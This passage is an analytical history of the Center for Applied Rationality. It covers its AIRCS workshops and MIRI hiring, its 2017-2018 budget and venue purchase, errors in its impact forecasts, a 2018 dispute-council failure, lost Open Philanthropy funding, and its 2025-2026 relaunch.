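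In a question-and-answer session on LessWrong that December, Salamon said the main purpose of AIRCS was to help people get their bearings on a subject that many found disorienting. She didn't like to describe it as outreach. Some newcomers, for example, became unsure whether they could still spend time or money on themselves when so much was at stake. She often treated the workshops as "sandboxes", where the staff could create small temporary cultures and see whether research flourished in them. She wanted MIRI and other long-term teams to benefit from what CFAR learned this way. She also defended keeping the mainline workshops, because trying techniques on many kinds of people kept CFAR from fitting the techniques too closely to AI alignment.

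The evidence on hiring is more concrete. MIRI hired one person full-time and took four interns from the 2018 workshops, and it saw good prospects of hiring about ten more within a year. By December 2019, CFAR reported that MIRI had hired six graduates. It also counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, at MIRI or elsewhere. Three had since left those positions. CFAR thought AIRCS had played a real part in nine of the 12 cases, or about one for every 27 of the roughly 240 places at 16 workshops of 15 people. It expected more cases to follow, since earlier programs had sometimes taken a couple of years to have an effect.

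But these hires also partly reflect how MIRI chose its staff. MIRI wrote that it typically drew its hires and job trials from AIRCS, so its new employees would tend to have attended the workshop whether or not they learned anything there. The effect of workshops is also hard to isolate in CFAR's broader figures. Of 66 technical researchers at five leading AI safety groups, 38 had attended some workshop, but CFAR claimed a causal role in "at least 15" of those careers. It admitted that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened otherwise. It also told readers who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact.

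Combining teaching with recruitment could be uncomfortable for participants too. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur described attending in 2019 while MIRI was considering him for an internship. The workshop included "circling", a group exercise in noticing and describing one's feelings, and he found being candid in front of people who might hire him extremely awkward. Instructors also asked participants to practice CFAR's techniques on a personal problem, and one of his biggest problems was that he needed a job. MIRI turned him down half a week later. He left the workshop without knowing what anyone could concretely do about AI alignment, but he was glad he had gone and thought the staff had taken good care of people.

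Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI recruiter involved, replied that Arthur had misunderstood some of what people said, including the point of circling, though he agreed that the situation was awkward and confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. Salamon answered that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that the staff were slowly adjusting it based on feedback. Another commenter, who had been at the 2016 machine learning workshop, had also left confused. But Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, had been to eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with other programmers.

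The last AIRCS workshops took place in early 2020, just before the pandemic. Salamon wrote in 2021 that the pandemic was not the main reason they hadn't resumed once vaccines were available. MIRI had ended the research programs it was hiring for, so it no longer had a reason to pay for the workshops.

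## What did 2017 cost, and did the plan for 2018 work out?

### The case for a house

CFAR took in about $1.5 million in 2017 from workshop fees, donations and grants. In its venue update, CFAR described this as the whole budget for its operations, 18 major programs and dozens of smaller events. Payroll was the largest expense. Venue rental was second, at almost $500,000, not counting food, supplies or laundry.

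CFAR's rent averaged about $41,000 a month, which covered around ten workshop days. It had been trying to buy a venue for over a year, and had turned down several mansions with inadequate septic systems, hostile neighbors or other hidden problems. By December it had agreed terms for the Bay Hill Mansion, a former bed and breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the Sonoma coast. It expected a mortgage and maintenance to cost around $10,000 a month, possibly as little as $6,000, and it would be able to use the house every day. Staff would also save most of the roughly 80 hours they spent setting up and packing away each workshop.

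CFAR estimated the saving at $380,000 a year or more, which was more than individual donors had given it in 2017. Its higher estimate of about $600,000 included rent it would avoid on extra workshops it had never held. Neither estimate included the down payment, for which CFAR hoped to get a grant.

### The plan for 2018

If CFAR got the house, Michaud wanted to spend about $1.2 million in 2018: $640,000 on payroll, $130,000 on office space and supplies, and $380,000 on programs. His draft schedule in CFAR's fundraiser post listed 27 programs.

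| Program | Number planned |
|---|---|
| Advanced workshops for alumni | 9 |
| Workshop on AI Safety Strategy (WAISS) | 7 |
| Workshops on modeling existential risk, or similar | 3 |
| Pilot programs | 3 |
| Mainline workshops | 2 |
| AI Summer Fellows Program | 1 |
| Instructor training series | 1 |
| Alumni reunion | 1 |

To forecast what this would achieve, Michaud used Keys's estimate that AI-focused programs had 3.3 times as much impact per participant as mainline workshops. He assumed that special programs had been 20% of the total in 2017 and would be 89% in 2018. If a mainline workshop counts as 1, the averages are:

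- 2017: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.46
- 2018: 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 3.3 = about 3.0

So the average participant would account for about 2.07 times as much impact as before. CFAR also planned 16 programs for newcomers instead of 12, a third more, which would bring the total to 2.75 times the impact of 2017. That is an increase of 175%, but Michaud told donors it was 275%.

Michaud made a mistake in the other direction when he compared the ideal plan with a fallback. If the fundraiser only matched the previous year's, CFAR would be $340,000 short and would run nine mainline workshops to raise money, and about 11 special programs instead of 24. He estimated that this fallback would have 55% of the ideal plan's impact. The ideal plan would therefore have 82% more impact than the fallback (1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82), but he wrote that it would have 45% more.

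He also wrote that the ideal plan needed 28% more money than CFAR had raised the year before. That figure probably came from dividing the missing $340,000 by the $1.2 million budget. But CFAR was asking individuals for $740,000, which is 85% more than the roughly $400,000 that a repeat of the last fundraiser would have brought in.

A larger problem is that the programs Michaud counted as special, 24 out of 27 (89%), must include most or all of the alumni workshops and pilots, although Keys had calculated the 3.3 figure for AI-focused programs. Michaud admitted in a footnote that he had lumped proven and unproven programs together. He had tried giving the unproven ones a factor of 3, which made almost no difference, but 3 was also a guess.

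The 20% figure is also doubtful. Nine of the 18 major programs in 2017 were mainline workshops, so about half were special if alumni workshops count as special. With each mainline workshop valued at 1 and each special program at 3.3, the 2017 total is 38.7. The 2018 schedule had three mainline workshops and 24 special programs, for a total of 82.2, or 2.1 times as much. Counting only programs for newcomers in both years gives about 2.5 times. Either way, the plan still looks much better than 2017, provided the 3.3 holds for programs CFAR had barely tried.

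### Would the seventh workshop be as good as the first?

The forecast also treats every special program as equally valuable. Michaud acknowledged that by the seventh WAISS of the year, CFAR might already have taken the best candidates, so the later workshops would do less good. But he argued that the best candidates were hard to identify in advance, that scheduling might spread them over the year anyway, and that CFAR would get better at running the workshop with practice. He decided to "call this a wash", and suggested that skeptics multiply the impact estimates by about 0.8, which would reduce 2.75 to 2.2.

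His argument is reasonable for a second or third workshop. But the largest special programs had about 23 participants, so seven workshops of that size would need around 160 people in one year who wanted to affect AI safety without doing technical research. CFAR had just failed to fill a sixth mainline workshop. Free programs were probably easier to fill, but finding enough people as promising as the first group is harder than filling the seats.

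Salamon argued to donors that the good CFAR did was almost proportional to the number of free programs, a claim that depended on the same assumption. In her comment under CFAR's retrospective, she added that this number rose roughly linearly with donations, at least for any amount donors were likely to give.

### Fees or donations

The commenter who wanted CFAR to keep selling $4,000 workshops liked the idea of a house, since CFAR could rent it cheaply to other groups when it was empty. But he thought a program that charges fees could grow much further than one that depends on donors. The commenter who feared that fees would push CFAR toward marketing and rich clients used to agree with him, but now thought the need for profit would distort CFAR's work, much as "publish or perish" distorts science. This second commenter also expected powerful AI fairly soon, and so cared less about benefits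 in the distant future.

The advocate of paid workshops had thought CFAR's mission was to teach as many people as possible. If its strategy depended on AI arriving within 10 or 20 years, he wanted the arguments for that timeline made public. He also doubted that donations would make CFAR independent, because having to ask for money limits independence.

Michaud's figures suggest that fees could not have supported CFAR. He expected a mainline workshop to make about $30,000 in profit, but only if CFAR limited scholarships. At that rate, CFAR would have had to run about 26 workshops a year to pay for its staff and office. Otherwise it would have needed much higher prices or a much smaller staff, and in 2017 it was planning neither.

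### What donors gave, and what ran

The fundraiser succeeded. On 27 February 2018 CFAR reported $768,000 from individuals and $800,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on existential risk, for the down payment. Open Philanthropy had renewed its support with $1 million over two years, so CFAR got more than the $400,000 Michaud had hoped an institution would give that year. Open Philanthropy judged that CFAR had largely met its milestones for improving the organization. It would evaluate the new grant mainly by whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs improved people's careers.

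Michaud called this "almost the best case scenario", except that the house would not be ready for workshops until about June or July. The purchase was complete by the time of CFAR's *May Newsletter*, and an August notice in its *Updates Archive* describes the venue as up and running after a few months of renovation. So for more than half of 2018, CFAR had to work without the building its whole schedule depended on.

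In the same February message, Michaud announced that he was stepping down as executive director because he considered CFAR healthy, well funded and on track. He stayed on as an adviser. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, a CFAR instructor and an early employee of the charity evaluator GiveWell, succeeded him.

CFAR's later reports show that the planned expansion didn't happen. In its December 2019 progress report, CFAR (2019) wrote that its total number of workshop days had been roughly constant for three years. The later reports don't include a program-by-program count for 2018, so it's unclear how many of the 27 programs ran.

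The mix of programs did change, and AIRCS and the summer fellows program made up about half of the workshop output. AIRCS had not been on Michaud's schedule, and WAISS, which had seven places on it, isn't mentioned in the progress report. AIRCS seems to have replaced WAISS as CFAR's main AI program, for a different group of people. In August 2018 CFAR was also planning a mentorship training in Prague for the fall. The next series of instructor training came a year late, in 2019.

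By Michaud's formula, if half the programs were special and the total number stayed the same, CFAR would have had about 1.5 times its 2017 impact, well short of 2.75. This estimate is rough because it treats workshop days as programs, leaves out special programs on other subjects, and gives AIRCS a multiplier that nobody had measured for it.

Michaud had called the lack of a venue CFAR's biggest bottleneck, but getting one did not lead to more workshop days. Staff capacity may have been the bigger constraint. Staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by December 2019, five gave burnout as a substantial reason. A former employee who had left "fairly burnt" in 2018 commented that hiring more operations staff would not have solved this. By the end of 2019, CFAR had considerably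 fewer staff than in the previous two years.

### The dispute council and the missed fundraiser

CFAR spent about $2.6 million in 2018 and took in $2.2 million, half of it from BERI, according to its financial overview (CFAR, 2019). About 40% of the spending, roughly $1 million, went to buying and renovating the house. At the promised saving of $380,000 a year, CFAR would have needed almost three years to recover that money. It had about a year and a half before the pandemic stopped its workshops, though it still owned the building.

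In 2017 CFAR appointed a council of three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR staff member, to hear disputes among alumni and recommend what to do. In 2018 the council looked into a complaint about a community member and advised against a ban. That September, three people published allegations that the same person had repeatedly violated consent and caused lasting harm.

The council responded with an email that made things worse. CFAR acknowledged in a statement on 21 September that the council had named an accuser who had trusted it to be discreet. The council also presented a narrow decision about access to CFAR's events as a verdict on all the accusations, and wrongly claimed to have already known everything in the new posts. CFAR provisionally banned the accused person and disbanded the council. It apologized and took the blame for giving the volunteers too little support and oversight.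 Later it changed its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct.

CFAR decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter because of the controversy, according to Timelines Wiki. By spring it was short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of EA donors, gave it $150,000 so it could avoid major cuts. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions* (2019), the fund manager wrote that CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good, but he was unsure whether it could keep having as much impact. He disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR gave operational support to LessWrong, where he worked.

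CFAR asked donors for money again in December 2019 and raised $225,552. This exceeded its $200,000 target but was less than a third of what individuals had given two years earlier. By then CFAR depended heavily on institutional grants, which had provided 84% of its income in 2019. Workshops had provided the other 16%.

### Open Philanthropy leaves

One of those institutions, Open Philanthropy, was about to stop funding CFAR. It had given about $500,000 a year since 2016. In early 2020 it made a final grant of $375,000, which it called an "exit grant" and described as about a year of operating support. CFAR expected to spend $115,000 a month that year, so the grant would cover a little over three months. Open Philanthropy must have meant a year of support for a much smaller CFAR, or for only part of its budget.

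Open Philanthropy gave no reasons on its grant page, but it may well have found the evidence for CFAR's programs too weak. In its 2018 renewal, it had asked for adequate evidence that the programs improved careers. In December 2019, CFAR admitted that it had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops and that it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals to funders. Open Philanthropy could equally have had doubts about CFAR's future, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, or have changed its own priorities.

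### The pause and the relaunch

When the pandemic ended in-person workshops, CFAR's staff took what they called a sabbatical, and that fall they tried offering coaching. CFAR later described the next five years as "hibernation", but it ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in fall 2022. The next mainline workshop was in November 2025, according to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*, and another followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

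CFAR set fees for the two pilots at $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income, with some financial aid, and hoped to roughly break even. About two-thirds of the material came from the old workshops. In the comments on the announcement, Sabien wrote that he would discourage his friends and family from going. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, though he thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants, and he did not trust the same people to do better now. He gave no details, and another commenter pointed out that this made the accusation impossible to answer. Salamon acknowledged Sabien's objection in CFAR's fundraising post that December and wrote that most of the people she had heard from were in favor of the relaunch.

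CFAR had about $129,000 at that point, enough for four months, and was looking for another $125,000 to $200,000. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR planned four workshops for 2026 and expected to lose about $130,600 on them, but a workshop with 25 participants paying full price would make a profit.

CFAR expected to spend about $285,000 on the house in 2026, or nearly $24,000 a month, compared with the $10,000 a month it had predicted in 2017. Some of the difference is inflation, and the new figure includes supplies for programs. CFAR hoped to recover about $200,000 by renting the house to other groups, as the commenter had suggested in 2017. *Bodega Bay Venue Rental Information* lists 12 bedrooms with 50 beds and a classroom for 40 people. After rental income and savings on its own events, CFAR expected the house to cost it $20,000 to $50,000 for the year. If necessary, CFAR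 could sell the house, which would pay for a few years at its new, much smaller scale.

Salamon had also changed her mind about who should pay. In 2017 she had asked donors to fund free programs because CFAR could aim them at AI risk. She now hoped that participants would eventually cover more of the cost, because that would give CFAR better feedback on whether its workshops were good. She was wary of donors who wanted an efficient way to turn money into good outcomes, and planned to close CFAR rather than go back to its old way of fundraising.

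Salamon later wrote on CFAR's page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that the fundraiser had fallen short of its goal. But the donations helped pay the staff working on new workshops, and at least one outside group had rented the house for a retreat. Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* in June 2026 that the next workshop would run from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. This would be only the second of the four workshops CFAR had hoped to hold that year.
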